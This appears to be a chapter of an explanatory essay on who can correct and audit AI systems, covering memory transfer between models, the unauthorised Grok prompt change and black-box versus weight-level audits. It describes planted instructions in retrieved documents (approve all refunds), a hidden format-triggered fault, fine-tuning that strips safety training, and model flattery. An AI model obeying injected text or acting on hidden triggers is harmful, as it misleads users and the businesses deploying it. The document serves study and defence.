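Mistral Large did better with Sonnet's rules than with its own, and with them it also beat Sonnet working without a memory. The main reason seems to be that Sonnet had solved more tasks. Sonnet had solved 49 tasks that Mistral Large never solved alone, and with Sonnet's rules Mistral Large succeeded in 31% of its attempts at them. Mistral Large had solved only seven that Sonnet never solved alone, and with Mistral Large's rules Sonnet succeeded in 32% of its attempts at those. Each model's rules appear about equally useful to the other, but Sonnet's figure is very uncertain because it comes from only seven tasks (95% interval 5% to 63%).

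Tablan and colleagues ran each condition once, on the same tasks that had produced the stores. Their result therefore shows that one model can use another's notes on a problem, which is most of what a company needs when it changes supplier, but not that every store will transfer. They cite an earlier study, *MemCollab*, in which moving a memory between models could make the second model perform worse than it did with no memory, because the notes also recorded habits of the model that wrote them.

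### The unauthorised change to Grok's prompt

Text is easy to tamper with for the same reasons it is easy to carry over and correct. In May 2025 Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, began bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in its replies to unrelated posts on the social network X. Journalists, courts and human rights groups have widely disputed those claims.

According to xAI's explanation, which VentureBeat printed in full, someone changed Grok's prompt without authorisation at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, directing it to give a specific response on a political topic. That person bypassed xAI's review process for prompt changes. The company promised to publish Grok's system prompts, add checks so that employees couldn't change them without review, and have a team monitor Grok's answers around the clock.

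xAI didn't name the person or release the wording, so outsiders have only the company's account. Grok also blamed a "rogue employee" in replies to users, but that adds nothing, because a model has no record of who edited its prompt. According to The Decoder (2025), xAI had blamed an unauthorised prompt change for an incident in February as well, so the existing safeguards had apparently failed twice in a few months.

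Publishing the prompts didn't fully solve the problem either. In July 2025 xAI blamed a series of antisemitic posts on a system prompt that included a line about not being afraid to offend people. Willison found that this line was missing from the history of published prompts, and suggested that xAI publish each new prompt automatically instead of by hand. A public copy is useful for checking a system only if it matches the text the model receives. A log of the full prompt behind each answer would be better evidence, although it would contain users' private messages.

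Producing the same effect by changing the weights would have been much harder, because it requires access to training and usually some testing, but the result would also have been harder to find. The fault planted in GPT-4.1, described earlier, showed only when a question asked for an unusual format, and nobody could have found it by reading the weights. Anyone with access to a prompt can read every sentence in it, and deleting one takes minutes, while even the quick rollback of GPT-4o's weights took about a day.

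The prompt also includes retrieved documents, and usually far more people can edit the document collection than the system prompt. At the shop, they might include everyone who writes product notes and every supplier who sends a description. If one of those descriptions contained an instruction to approve all refunds, the instruction would enter the prompt whenever the retriever and ranker selected that page.

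Instructions in the files a model reads may become more dangerous as models improve. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra follows instructions better than its predecessors but can also be more sensitive to instructions in files, and strongly recommends checking those files. OpenAI also suggests stating in the prompt whose instructions take priority. That should help with accidental conflicts, but it seems unwise to rely on it against someone trying to get around it.

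Agents that write their own memory add another way to change the prompt. Tablan and colleagues' system saves nothing until a conversation has ended and feedback has arrived, so an agent can't store a confident mistake halfway through. A filter then rejects malicious entries. But in their experiment the feedback was always accurate and nobody attacked the store, so these precautions were largely untested.

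### What each party can correct

A model's developer can change the model's weights and the system prompts in its own products, so it is the only party that can fix a fault for everyone. Changing a system prompt is faster than changing the weights, but it doesn't help businesses that rent the same model and write their own prompts. Those businesses have to wait for new weights and then test them.

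A company that deploys the model controls its own instructions, documents, ranker and memory, which is enough to fix the refund policy and probably most factual mistakes about the company itself. If the fault is in the weights, the company can try to suppress it with instructions, switch models or complain to the supplier. It can also keep better records than the supplier does. OpenAI scheduled its service for storing reusable prompts to close on 30 November 2026 and told customers to move the text into their own application code. A company can require a second person to approve each change to that code and can restore any earlier version.

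A customer of the shop can correct only the current conversation. If the assistant states the wrong refund period, the customer can paste in the right page and the assistant may then correct itself, but the next customer will get the same wrong answer. This limit protects the shop, since a customer who could change the policy for everyone could grant themselves a refund. Users are still good at noticing faults. In the Grok case, users' screenshots made the problem obvious within hours, but only xAI could remove the text that caused it.

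### What an outside auditor can check

An auditor needs to find faults more than to fix them, and this may take more access than the deploying company has. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that sending text and reading the replies isn't enough. An auditor can test only a tiny fraction of possible inputs, so a clean result doesn't show that a fault is absent. To find the planted fault in the GPT-4.1 models, for example, an auditor would have had to guess the unusual format, and under one of the system prompts even the right guess would have revealed nothing.

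An auditor who has a model's weights can examine its activations, use gradients to search for inputs that make it fail, and fine-tune it. Fine-tuning is useful because safety training may hide a dangerous ability without removing it. Casper and colleagues cite several studies in which fine-tuning on a small number of harmful examples undid almost all of a model's safety training. An auditor who repeats that procedure learns what a thief could do with stolen weights, or what a customer could do with a fine-tuning service.

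Their example of studying activations is less convincing. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a model changes its answers to please conservative or liberal users. They argue that if no classifier can tell from the model's activations which kind of user is writing, this is stronger evidence against flattery than any number of sample conversations. That is true, but a capable model that reads "I'm a conservative" will almost certainly represent that fact somewhere in its activations. The classifier would then succeed, and the auditor would still have to find out whether the model uses the information.

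There are also arguments for text-only audits. Google told European lawmakers in 2021 that testing a system's inputs and outputs would always be better than direct access to its source code. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated. It is somewhat plausible for source code, which reveals little about what a trained model will do, but much less so for weights. They also concede that some text-only attacks on language models rival those that use gradients. Researchers developed several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 using open models, then sent the resulting text to the closed ones, which an auditor with text access can also do.

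The developer mainly worries that an auditor might leak the weights. Casper and colleagues suggest letting auditors run their own programs on the model without copying it, perhaps after developing them on a mock version. This is hard to secure because some harmless-looking outputs, such as weights multiplied by activations, could let someone reconstruct the weights. Auditors could instead work at the developer's offices. The International Atomic Energy Agency already sends more than 300 inspectors to nuclear sites, and financial auditors handle confidential records under threat of legal penalties.

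The basic argument has held up since 2024, because no number of clean replies can rule out a fault. The evidence about which attacks work best is old and may not apply to current models. Ordinary OpenAI customers also have less access than they did in 2024. Casper and colleagues cited OpenAI's fine-tuning service for GPT-3.5 as an example of using a model's weights without seeing them, but that service is closing. OpenAI's strongest GPT-6 models don't return probabilities. An auditor who wants more than text from them needs a special agreement with OpenAI, which gives OpenAI a say in how thorough the audit is.

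Someone with full access to Grok's weights in May 2025 would still not have found what was wrong with it, because the cause was in its prompt. Casper and colleagues also call for what they call "outside-the-box" access, which covers training data, internal test results and details of how a company deploys its model. For a system that a ranker steers, those details should include the system prompt, the document collection, the ranker, any written memory and a dated record of who changed each of them.
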